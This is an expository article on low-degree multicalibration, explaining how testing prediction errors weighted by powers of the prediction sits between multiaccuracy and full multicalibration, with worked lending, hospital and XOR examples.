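# Low-degree multicalibration: what testing predictions against functions of themselves adds to multiaccuracy

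## Predictions, groups and the two standard guarantees

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two standards for models that predict probabilities about people, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan or that a patient needs a hospital bed. Both compare predictions with outcomes within many groups of people. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in each group to closely match the average outcome. Multicalibration requires this match at every level of the prediction within each group, which makes it stronger but harder to achieve. Both standards come from work on algorithmic fairness in the late 2010s. Low-degree multicalibration, introduced in 2022, is a series of increasingly strict standards between the two.

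### The setting

Each person has features x (such as income, age and past diagnoses) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A predictor is a function f that turns the features into a prediction f(x), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that y = 1. The true probability that y = 1 for a person with features x is f*(x). A perfect predictor would have f(x) = f*(x) for everyone.

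Nobody observes f*(x). A borrower repays or defaults, so the data contain a 1 or a 0, never a probability such as 0.7. Training a model to minimise its squared error does push f towards f*, but Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the size of the remaining error does not show whether the outcome is close to a coin flip or follows a definite pattern too complicated for the model. A usable standard therefore has to work from x, f(x) and y alone.

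Calibration, a classical idea from the forecasting literature, is such a standard. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the people who receive prediction v, a fraction v have the outcome:

E[y | f(x) = v] = v, for every value v that f gives.

Here E means the average over the population, and the vertical bar means "among those with". On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. People can therefore act on the forecast as if it were the true probability. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day brings a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one brings a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever it is at least 0.1, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to apply the same rule to the forecast.

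Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. A forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Calibration is also averaged over the whole population, so a disease model can be calibrated while its predictions are wrong for patients with a particular medical history, if there are few enough of them.

### Testing within groups

The remedy is to run the comparison inside groups. A group function c(x) is 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else, with values in between allowed for partial membership. C is the collection of group functions chosen for testing. The groups can overlap. For example, one might be women, another people over sixty, and a third women over sixty with diabetes.

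Testing predictions on every conceivable group would amount to demanding f* itself, which a small sample of binary outcomes cannot reveal. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, illustrate the problem with an auditor who, after the outcomes are in, finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have neglected these people, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore holds the predictor responsible only for groups that a computation of limited size could have picked out from the features beforehand, for example by combining four attributes or following a small decision tree. Allowing larger computations gives stronger protection.

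That paper, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum posted in 2017 and published in 2018, introduced multicalibration. It also contained a weaker condition, under the name "accurate in expectation", which is the forerunner of multiaccuracy. The formulation now in use comes from Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, a paper that appeared at a conference the following year. A predictor is multiaccurate over C, with tolerance α, if

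|E[c(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every c in C.

The quantity y − f(x) is the error for one person, and multiplying by c(x) wipes out everyone outside the group. Multiaccuracy thus keeps the average error near zero on each group. (Kim and his co-authors wrote the error the other way round and used group functions that can be negative, which comes to the same thing.)

Full multicalibration repeats this at each level of the prediction. Predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, and very few people may share exactly the same one, so Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, cut the range into intervals of width δ and require

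|E[c(x) · 1{f(x) in I} · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every c in C and every interval I,

where 1{f(x) in I} is 1 when the prediction falls in the interval and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 there are ten tests for each group, where multiaccuracy has one. Those ten tests add up to the multiaccuracy test, so a predictor that passes them all at tolerance α is multiaccurate with tolerance 10α at worst. Nothing forces the multiplier to be an interval marker, and the standards in between come from choosing other functions of the prediction.

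### A check with numbers

Suppose a lender gives each of 1,000 applicants a predicted chance of repayment of either 0.8 or 0.4. Two hundred of the applicants belong to a group in C.

| Prediction | Group: applicants | Group: repaid | Others: applicants | Others: repaid | All: applicants | All: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 60 | 400 | 340 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 400 | 140 | 500 | 200 |

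The scores are perfectly calibrated over the whole population, because 400 of the 500 people with a score of 0.8 repaid, as did 200 of the 500 with a score of 0.4. The group also passes the multiaccuracy test exactly, because its average prediction is 0.6 and 120 of its 200 members repaid.

Yet the score does not predict repayment within the group, whose members repaid at a rate of 60% whether the lender gave them 0.8 or 0.4. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, it rejects half the group even though they repay as often as the half it approves, and the approved half defaults at twice the rate that the score implied. This predictor fails full multicalibration because the errors of −0.2 and +0.2 fall in different intervals and cannot cancel.

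Whether it fails depends on the tolerance. The group members with a score of 0.8 are a tenth of the population, so their test comes to 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.02, and a tolerance of 0.02 would allow an error of 20 percentage points. Every test of this form scales the average error by the group share μ_c, the fraction of the population in group c. A tolerance of α on the multiaccuracy test therefore becomes a tolerance of α/μ_c on the average error inside the group. At α = 0.02, a group with a fifth of the population may have an average error of up to 0.1. For a group with 1% of the population the bound is 2, which is no constraint because errors can never exceed 1.

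Authors handle this differently, and a tolerance from one paper does not carry over to another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measured the error inside the group and left out groups below a minimum size. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. They used a tolerance of 0.01 and excluded groups below 0.1% of the sample to avoid fitting noise in very small groups.

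A single number often stands in for the whole list of calibration tests. The expected calibration error, or ECE, takes the absolute bias at each prediction value and weights it by how often the predictor gives that value:

ECE = Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · |E[y | f(x) = v] − v|.

In the lending example, the ECE is 0 for the whole population and 0.2 within the group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error for many groups as the largest ECE over all groups in C, after weighting each by its share of the population, which would be 0.04 here. A known defect of ECE is that it conditions on exact prediction values, so a tiny change to a forecast, from 60% to 59.999% on some days, can split one value into two and make the measured error jump. Gopalan and Hu give this as one reason to look for other measures.

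### Scores that are right on average

Two different harms can hide behind a correct group average, and only one of them separates the two standards.

The mortgage example of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows the other fault, giving the same score to people who differ. In it, most members of a disadvantaged community are unlikely to repay a loan. The lender focuses on more profitable borrowers elsewhere, and its algorithm gives every member of the community the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The score is correct on average and even calibrated within the community, but the lender denies loans to every member who would have repaid. If the community as a whole is the only group in C, neither multiaccuracy nor multicalibration rules this score out. Both do once C contains a group made up of the qualified members. In the lending table, by contrast, scores differ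 where the people do not, and the multiaccuracy test on the group does not detect this.

Correcting for a richer collection of groups also improved calibration in a hospital study. Lett and her colleagues trained models on records from two Boston hospitals to predict which emergency patients would need admission. Across groups defined by race or ethnicity together with gender, the uncorrected models had an average expected calibration error of 0.083 at one hospital and 0.111 at the other. Correcting for each attribute separately reduced these averages to 0.074 and 0.086. Correcting for combinations of the attributes reduced them to 0.065 and 0.080, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

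Some critics of risk scores would rather equalise error rates, so that people with the same outcome have the same average score whatever their group. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors argued against making that the general rule. Suppose it rains on eight winter days in ten in one city and on two in ten in another. A forecaster who always gives a 0.8 chance of rain in the first city and 0.2 in the second could hardly do better, yet days that turn out sunny get a much higher forecast of rain in the first city than in the second. Even the true probabilities would therefore fail the equal-error test. They satisfy multiaccuracy and multicalibration for every possible C, so neither standard ever requires a predictor to move away from the truth.

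"The truth" here means the truth about y, and someone has to choose y. A well-documented bad choice is a commercial score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably partly because they had poorer access to care. The score was therefore close to calibrated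 for cost in both races but not for illness. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of patients above the enrolment threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The score was roughly calibrated within groups when the outcome was cost, but not when it was health. No test in this family could have detected the failure from the cost data alone, and Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues said explicitly that multicalibration does not deal with unfair data.

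Testing within groups does find the problem once a better outcome is used. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic records released by the original team and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall the score looked very accurate, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. They then sorted patients into five sets by the features that predict illness. In the sickest set, a third of the records, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions, and in the four healthier sets it was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72. Black patients were more likely than White patients to be in the sickest set (49% against 33%), and within that set the score understated their illness by more than it did for White patients. A model trained on illness instead of cost had no detectable error in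 any of the five sets.

Each of these tests checked the average error in one set, as multiaccuracy does. They found a lot, which is a point in favour of multiaccuracy, the less demanding standard. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, report that earlier work had already used it to improve calibration for subgroups of patients. But Modenesi and colleagues also warn that opposite errors can still cancel inside a set, as they do in the lending table. Full multicalibration closes that gap, but it needs more labelled examples and computing, and these requirements climb steeply when the outcome has more than two possible values. Gopalan and colleagues therefore asked whether some intermediate standard could keep the important properties of multicalibration with requirements close to those of multiaccuracy.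 If there is one, would it catch a lender whose scores mean nothing inside a group, and what else would it add?

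## Tests that multiply the error by a function of the prediction

The lender's errors of −0.2 at a score of 0.8 and +0.2 at a score of 0.4 cancel in the multiaccuracy test, but not if we multiply each error by the score before averaging. Each half of the group is a tenth of the population, so the average comes to

0.1 × 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.008.

Predicting the true probabilities would give 0. Degree 2 adds this test, and the lender fails it at any tolerance below 0.008. The negative sign means that the high scores are too high relative to the low ones.

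### One test, many weights

Gopalan and colleagues put such tests into a general form. Besides the collection C of groups, it takes a family W of weight functions, each of which turns a prediction into a number between 0 and 1. A predictor passes with tolerance α if

|E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α, for every c in C and every w in W.

The true probabilities pass the tests for every W, as they do for every C, because y − f*(x) averages to zero among people with the same features. Enlarging W therefore makes the standard stricter without ruling out the true probabilities. Anyone who has the features, predictions and labels can estimate the average in each test.

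The choice of W determines the standard. Multiaccuracy uses only the constant weight 1, and degree-k multicalibration uses the powers 1, f, f² and so on up to f^(k−1). Smooth multicalibration uses every 1-Lipschitz weight, meaning that |w(u) − w(v)| ≤ |u − v| for any two predictions u and v. Kakade and Foster used such functions in 2008 to define a calibration test for a whole population. Full multicalibration uses interval markers.

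The lender's group shows how the families differ.

| Weight functions | Standard | Largest test value on the lender's group |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 1 | Multiaccuracy (degree 1) | 0 |
| 1 and f | Degree 2 | 0.008 |
| 1, f and f² | Degree 3 | 0.0096 |
| All 1-Lipschitz functions | Smooth multicalibration | 0.008 |
| Markers of intervals of width 0.1 | Full multicalibration | 0.02 |

For any weight w, the test on this group equals, up to sign, 0.02 times the difference between w(0.8) and w(0.4). A 1-Lipschitz weight can differ by at most 0.4 between those scores, and w = f reaches that maximum. The square differs by 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, which gives a slightly larger value. An interval marker that is 1 at one score and 0 at the other differs by 1, which gives 0.02.

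Degree-k multicalibration needs only k tests per group, although it covers infinitely many weights. The test is linear in the weight, so its value for the weight 0.3 + 0.7f is 0.3 times its value for 1 plus 0.7 times its value for f. A predictor that passes the tests for 1, f, …, f^(k−1) at tolerance α therefore passes for every polynomial of degree k−1 whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Gopalan and his co-authors define the standard by these polynomials, with values between 0 and 1. Larger coefficients loosen the guarantee in proportion, so for the weight (2f − 1)² = 4f² − 4f + 1, which picks out predictions far from 0.5, the guarantee is only 9α. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) uses the same linearity to extend tests on intervals to a much richer class of weights.

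The expected calibration error also fits the template, since Gopalan and Hu show that it equals the largest test value over all weights between −1 and 1. The best weight is +1 where outcomes exceed the prediction on average and −1 where they fall short, which makes every bias positive. For the lender's group, this gives 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, the weighted ECE computed earlier.

### Why the weight f gives degree 2

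The numbering looks off by one, since degree k uses powers only up to k−1. But the weight multiplies an error that itself contains f, so the product contains f^k. If the test with weight f^(k−1) is exactly zero, then

E[c(x) f(x)^(k−1) f*(x)] = E[c(x) f(x)^k].

We can replace the labels with f* because they average to f* among people with the same features. The right-hand side is the kth moment of the predictions in the group (the average of their kth power), multiplied by the group share. The degree is the number of moments that the tests constrain.

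No number of labels is enough to check that the second moment of the predictions matches that of the true probabilities f*, although this would be a more natural requirement, since multiaccuracy does the same for the first moment. A label is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and labels cannot distinguish coin flips from a pattern too complicated to detect. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no feasible computation can tell the halves apart. The average of f*² in that population is 0.5, whereas it would be 0.25 if everyone had a 1/2 chance of the outcome.

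The degree-2 condition avoids the difficulty by using f* only once, in the product f · f*, which can be estimated from labels. It gives an inequality between the two second moments instead of an equality, and much of what it guarantees follows from that inequality.

### What a tolerance is worth in another standard

Raising the degree only adds tests, so a predictor that passes at degree k passes at every lower degree with the same tolerance. Moving between the other standards changes the tolerance, drastically in one case.

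Smooth multicalibration at α implies degree-k multicalibration at (k−1)α, so for degree 2 the bound stays at α. Between 0 and 1, the power f^(k−1) rises at most k−1 times as fast as f, so dividing it by k−1 produces a 1-Lipschitz weight. Smooth multicalibration bounds the error under this weight by α, and multiplying by k−1 gives the degree-k bound.

Full multicalibration implies smooth multicalibration, but with a much larger loss in tolerance. Suppose a predictor passes the interval tests at tolerance β with intervals of width δ. Any smooth weight can be replaced by a step function that is constant on each interval, which changes the test value by at most δ. The step function is a sum of 1/δ interval indicators with coefficients of at most 1, so its test value is at most β/δ. For a binary outcome, the smooth tolerance is therefore α = β/δ + δ. Solving for β gives the result as Gopalan and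 colleagues state it: full multicalibration at αδ − δ² implies smooth multicalibration at α, provided that δ is smaller than α and divides 1 evenly.

If α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the interval tests need a tolerance of 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0025 on each of twenty intervals, which is forty times stricter than α. This width allows the loosest tolerance, because αδ − δ² is largest at δ = α/2, where it equals α²/4. The ratio grows as α shrinks, so a smooth tolerance of 0.01 requires a full tolerance of 0.000025, which is 400 times stricter.

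Part of this loss is unavoidable, because twenty interval errors of 0.005 in the same direction add up to a multiaccuracy error of 0.1. But the conversion assumes the worst case, and a given predictor may do far better. The lender's errors reach 0.02 on the interval tests, eight times the limit of 0.0025, but only 0.008 on the smooth tests. Someone who needs only degree 2 would therefore waste a lot of effort by training for full multicalibration and converting.

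### Recalibration that cannot help

A test value such as −0.008 is hard to interpret by itself, but it becomes easier if we ask whether applying a simple formula to a group's predictions could improve them.

Let q be a polynomial of degree k−1, and replace the prediction f by f + q(f) within a group. Expanding the square gives the new squared error:

E[c (y − f − q(f))²] = E[c (y − f)²] − 2E[c q(f)(y − f)] + E[c q(f)²].

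The middle term is a combination of degree-k tests. If these are all zero, it vanishes, and the last term can only add to the error, so no correction of this form helps. Conversely, if the test with weight f^j has a nonzero value b, adding b·f^j to the prediction makes the middle term outweigh the last one and lowers the squared error by at least b². Exact degree-k multicalibration therefore means that adding a polynomial of degree k−1 in f to the prediction does not lower the squared error on any group in C. The tests are the first-order conditions of a convex problem. These conditions hold when the slope is zero in every direction, which in a convex problem happens only at a minimum.

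At degree 1 the only correction is to add a constant to the prediction f, while at degree 2 the corrected prediction is a + b·f. Ordinary linear regression of the outcome on f gives the a and b that minimise the squared error. Degree-2 multicalibration means that this regression has intercept 0 and slope 1 within every group in C where the predictions vary. In the lender's group the intercept is 0.6 and the slope is 0, and replacing the scores with the regression line lowers the group's mean squared error from 0.28 to 0.24.

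With a tolerance α above zero, the slope can differ from 1 by at most 2α divided by the product of the group's share of the population and the variance of f within the group. The lender's scores have a variance of 0.04 in a group that makes up a fifth of the population, so guaranteeing a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 would take a tolerance of 0.0004. A tolerance of 0.01 only limits the deviation to 2.5, which is too loose to be useful.

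Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove the matching result for smooth weights over a whole population. With weights between −1 and 1, if the largest smooth test is s, the best smooth correction lowers the squared error by at least s² and at most 2s. They also show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction that is a function of the prediction lowers the squared error. The standards thus differ in the corrections they rule out: constants, polynomials, smooth functions, or all functions of the prediction.

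### The calibration slope in medicine

Medical statisticians have long used something close to the degree-2 test. In 1958 David Cox proposed checking probabilities with a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the prediction:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(f / (1 − f)),

where p is the recalibrated probability. A good model should have a calibration intercept a of 0 and a calibration slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is the usual result of fitting a complicated model to too little data.

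Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, which indicates that the model overestimated risk, and the slope was 0.63. At that slope, a tenfold difference in predicted odds between two patients means only about a fourfold difference in their actual odds.

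Van Calster and his colleagues rank four levels of calibration that parallel the hierarchy here. Mean calibration compares the average prediction with the overall event rate, which is multiaccuracy with the whole population as the only group. Weak calibration requires the intercept to be 0 and the slope to be 1. Moderate calibration is calibration in the sense used so far. Strong calibration requires the right probability for every combination of features, which they dismiss as utopian. Only strong calibration requires calibration within groups, and it does so for every group at once.

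Weak calibration is not quite degree 2 on the whole population, because it uses a different weight. Fitting Cox's regression means minimising logarithmic loss instead of squared error, and the intercept of 0 and slope of 1 are optimal when

E[y − f] = 0 and E[ln(f / (1 − f)) · (y − f)] = 0.

The weight is the log-odds of f, whereas in degree 2 it is f itself. Log-odds have no upper limit. They are 2.2 for a prediction of 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. The weight f never exceeds 1, which limits how much any one person can contribute.

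An example from Błasiok and colleagues shows that predictions can meet Cox's condition without exactly meeting the degree-2 condition. Half the population has outcome 0 and a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half has outcome 1 and x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability is 0 below x = −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression on x fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. Its calibration intercept and slope are exactly 0 and 1, because Cox's correction only turns one logistic curve in x into another, and the fitted curve is already the best one. A linear regression of the outcome on the prediction has a slope of about 0.96, so the degree-2 test gives a small nonzero value, roughly −0.005.

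The model is badly calibrated even though both numbers look good. Near x = 1 it predicts about 0.8, but half the people just below that point have the outcome, and all of those just above it do. Van Calster and colleagues give the same warning about intercepts and slopes in general, and prefer to plot the whole calibration curve. But they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve, and consider it defensible to check only the intercept and slope in small datasets. Low-degree multicalibration is a similar compromise, applied to many groups at once.

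### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Another way to judge a predictor f is by how well it simulates real outcomes. For each person, the simulation draws an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability f(x). Dwork, Kim and their co-authors call f outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher, meaning a test procedure in a chosen class, accepts real and simulated cases with nearly the same probability.

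Their illustration is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files, each with an outcome that is either real or simulated. The paper defines four levels of access:

- the board receives only the files and outcomes;
- it also receives the prediction for each patient in the sample;
- it may run the program on any patient it likes, including invented ones;
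- it may read the program's code.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the lowest level corresponds to multiaccuracy and the next to full multicalibration. The two highest levels go beyond the multicalibration hierarchy. If counting certain patterns in networks is as hard as is commonly assumed, then for some populations no efficient predictor can satisfy a board with the access those levels give it, even if the board runs only fast tests.

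The weighted test fits between the two lowest levels. A distinguisher can reject everyone outside group c and everyone with outcome 0, and accept the remaining cases with probability w(f(x)). It then accepts real cases with probability E[c · w(f) · y] and simulated ones with probability E[c · w(f) · f]. The difference is E[c · w(f) · (y − f)], which is the quantity Gopalan and colleagues test. The weight describes how the distinguisher uses the prediction. With a constant weight, it doesn't use the prediction at all. The indicator function of an interval can jump when the prediction changes slightly, while a polynomial changes only gradually.

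If the program simulates a patient's outcome j times, the chance that all j draws are 1 is f(x)^j. A degree-k distinguisher that uses powers of the prediction therefore doesn't need the prediction itself. It can use up to k−1 extra simulated outcomes for the same patient and accept only if they are all 1. At degree 2, it gets one extra draw.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest example that separates the two lowest levels. The population has two equally common types of people, all with a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor gives 0 to one type and 1 to the other. Its average over the whole population is right, so it is multiaccurate. The degree-2 test multiplies the error by the prediction and comes to 0.5 × 1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25 instead of 0, so the predictor fails it.

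### Small changes to the predictions

A tiny change to the predictions can greatly increase the ECE. Suppose that half the population has the outcome and the predictor gives everyone 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated. If the predictor instead gives 0.49 to the people without the outcome and 0.51 to the people with it, every prediction moves towards the truth. Yet the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, because everyone given 0.51 has the outcome and nobody given 0.49 does.

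Sorting predictions into intervals doesn't reliably solve the problem. With twenty equal intervals, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions, and the interval tests give 0.245. With nineteen, both predictions fall into the middle interval and their errors cancel. Gopalan and Hu point out that the measured error can vary between 0 and nearly 1/2 depending on whether the number of intervals is even or odd.

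Low-degree tests are much less sensitive to small changes in the predictions. In this example, the degree-2 test on the whole population changes from 0 to 0.0049. In general, Gopalan and colleagues prove that changing the predictions by δ on average changes a degree-k test by at most (2k−1)δ, or 0.03 here.

The proof adds two effects of changing the prediction. The error y − f changes by the same amount as the prediction and is multiplied by a weight of at most 1. The weight f^(k−1) changes by at most k−1 times that amount and is multiplied by an error of at most 1. For a binary outcome, the total is at most kδ, slightly better than the published bound, which also covers outcomes with several classes. Rounding predictions to two decimals typically moves them by about 0.0025, so it can shift a degree-2 test by at most about 0.005. An interval marker has no such limit, because it jumps from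 0 to 1 at the interval's boundary.

Because of this stability, smooth tests can miss errors that matter to people who act on a sharp threshold. If the predictions in the example are swapped, so that the people with the outcome get 0.49 and the others get 0.51, the degree-2 test gives only −0.0051. No smooth test gives a larger value in size, so the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01. But if the outcome is repaying a loan, a lender who approved everyone above 0.5 would approve exactly the people who default. The interval tests with a boundary at 0.5 would reach 0.255. According to Gopalan and Hu, a small smooth calibration error does protect people who blur their threshold by adding random noise to the prediction, but with an error of ε, their loss may still be of the order of √ε.

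## What degree 2 guarantees within a group that degree 1 does not

In the lending example, scores differ by 0.4 between two halves of a group that repay at the same rate. Degree 1 permits this because it constrains only the group's average prediction. Under degree 2, predictions within a group can vary no more than the true probabilities do. Gopalan and colleagues proved this in 2022, and they report that nobody had shown a comparable bound before, even for full multicalibration. It follows that predictions within a group cannot be negatively correlated with the outcomes, and that they cannot separate people with the outcome from people without it more sharply than the true probabilities would.

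### The variance bound

Write E_c for an average within group c, where partial members count in proportion to their membership, and f and f* for f(x) and f*(x). Suppose first that the tests come out at exactly zero. The two tests of degree 2 then give

E_c[f] = E_c[f*] and E_c[f²] = E_c[f f*].

The second equation mixes predictions with true probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the averages of the squares, separates them:

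E_c[f f*] ≤ √(E_c[f²] · E_c[f*²]).

Now replace the left side by E_c[f²], divide both sides by √E_c[f²], and square. This leaves

E_c[f²] ≤ E_c[f*²].

(If every prediction in the group is 0, we cannot divide, but the inequality is obvious.) Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and f and f* have equal averages, so Var_c(f) ≤ Var_c(f*).

Expanding a square shows how large the gap is:

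E_c[(f* − f)²] = E_c[f*²] − 2E_c[f f*] + E_c[f²] = E_c[f*²] − E_c[f²].

Within the group, the variance of the true probabilities f* exceeds the variance of the predictions f by exactly the mean squared distance between f and f*. Requiring the two variances to be equal, in addition to the two tests, would make that distance zero, so f would have to match f* for practically everyone in the group.

Anyone with labels can run the two tests that imply the inequality, although they can't check the inequality directly because Var_c(f*) is unknown. If the predictions in a group pass both tests and have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true probabilities in that group must have a standard deviation of at least 0.15. If everyone in the lender's group has the same true chance of repaying, 0.6, the only scores that pass both tests are 0.6 for everyone.

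Degree 2 prevents a predictor from scoring members of a group differently when there is no real difference between them, but it still allows a predictor to miss real differences. The mortgage lender's uniform score, for example, satisfies the bound because its variance is zero.

### Overconfidence that looks like accuracy

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population in which half the people have a true probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. A predictor gives 1 to the first half and 0 to the second. With the whole population as the only group, the degree-1 test comes to

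0.5 × (0.7 − 1) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0) = 0,

so the predictor is multiaccurate. The degree-2 test comes to 0.5 × 1 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.15, because the second half has a weight of 0. The table compares this predictor with the true probabilities and with a predictor that gives everyone 0.5.

| | True probabilities | Predicts 1 and 0 | Predicts 0.5 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
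| Variance of the predictions | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean prediction among people with the outcome | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Mean prediction among people without it | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Degree-1 test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree-2 test | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

The mean predictions among people with and without the outcome are called the generalised true and false positive rates. The overconfident predictor does better than the true probabilities on both rates, because its predictions are higher on average for people who have the outcome and lower on average for people who don't. (The paper prints 0.58 for the true probabilities' generalised false positive rate, but the correct figure is 0.42.) Someone who chose between models by these rates would therefore pick the overconfident one.

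Degree 2 rules this out. A person with true probability f* ends up among those with the outcome a fraction f* of the time, so the mean prediction among them weights each person by f*:

E_c[f | y = 1] = E_c[f f*] / E_c[f*].

When both tests are zero, the right side equals E_c[f²] / E_c[f]. The second moment of f is at least the square of its mean and at most the second moment of f*, which gives

E_c[f] ≤ E_c[f | y = 1] ≤ E_c[f* | y = 1].

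In the example, a predictor that passes must average between 0.50 and 0.58 among people with the outcome and, by the same argument, between 0.42 and 0.50 among people without it.

The difference between these two averages measures how well the predictor separates the two kinds of people. If both tests are zero, the difference equals Var_c(f) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the outcome rate in the group. Someone who trusts that a predictor passes both tests can therefore calculate the difference from the predictions alone. For the true probabilities, the formula gives 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, which matches 0.58 − 0.42. For the overconfident predictor, it gives 1, but the actual difference is 0.40.

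With more than two possible outcomes, the same reasoning applies to a confusion matrix, which records how often one label is mistaken for another. If we draw a simulated label for each person from the predicted probabilities, the true label is i and the simulated one is j with probability E_c[f_i* f_j], where subscripts indicate the label. Gopalan and colleagues show that degree 2 keeps every entry of this matrix within α/μ_c of E_c[f_i f_j], which can again be computed from the predictions alone. They also extend the bound on true positives to sets of labels, such as all the labels for kinds of cat in an image classifier, although the slack grows at least as fast as the square of the number of labels in the set.

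How many predictors does the extra test exclude? In the population with risks of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose that a predictor gives a to the high-risk half and b to the low-risk half. Degree 1 requires only that a + b = 1. Any a from 0 to 1 will do, including a = 0.3, which ranks the two halves in the wrong order. Substituting b = 1 − a into the degree-2 condition gives

a(0.7 − a) + (1 − a)(a − 0.7) = −2(a − 0.7)(a − 0.5) = 0.

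The only remaining solutions are a = 0.7, which gives the true probabilities, and a = 0.5, which gives the constant prediction. With more than two types of people, there are also solutions in between. If each predictor is a point with one coordinate per type, scaled by how common that type is, the predictors that meet both conditions lie on a sphere, with the constant prediction and the true probabilities at opposite ends of a diameter.

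### Predictions that run the wrong way

Too much variation is not the only thing that can go wrong inside a multiaccurate group. The predictions may also be higher for the people who are less likely to have the outcome. The covariance

Cov_c(f, y) = E_c[f y] − E_c[f] · E_c[y]

is positive if higher predictions tend to go with the outcome in the group, and negative if they tend to go with its absence. When both tests are zero, E_c[f y] equals E_c[f²] and E_c[y] equals E_c[f], so the covariance equals Var_c(f). This is another way of stating that the regression of y on f has a slope of 1. It follows that

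0 ≤ Cov_c(f, y) = Var_c(f) ≤ Var_c(f*) = Cov_c(f*, y).

In the lender's group, the covariance is 0 although the scores have a variance of 0.04.

Under degree 1 alone, the covariance can be negative, and standard methods can produce a predictor with negative covariance. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with two binary features, x₁ and x₂, where the outcome occurs exactly when the features differ (XOR). The collection C contains four groups, which are the people with x₁ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

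| x₁, x₂ | Share of population | Outcome | Regression prediction | Any multiaccurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | a |
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 − a |
| 1, 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 − 2a |
| 1, 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 2a |

A least-squares regression on the four group functions can only add a contribution from x₁ to a contribution from x₂, so it cannot represent XOR. The best it can do is to ignore x₁ and predict 1/3 when x₂ = 0 and 2/3 when x₂ = 1. Logistic regression on the same groups gives the same predictions. (The paper lists the two values the other way round, but the covariance it reports belongs to the order used here.)

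These predictions look good on the usual checks. The average prediction is right in all four groups, so the predictor is multiaccurate. It is also calibrated over the whole population, because a third of the people with x₂ = 0 have the outcome, as do two thirds of those with x₂ = 1. But look at the group x₁ = 1. Everyone in it who gets 1/3 has the outcome, and nobody who gets 2/3 does. The covariance there is

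1/2 × 1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/12.

A decision-maker who used the scores to rank the members of this group would do better to turn the ranking upside down.

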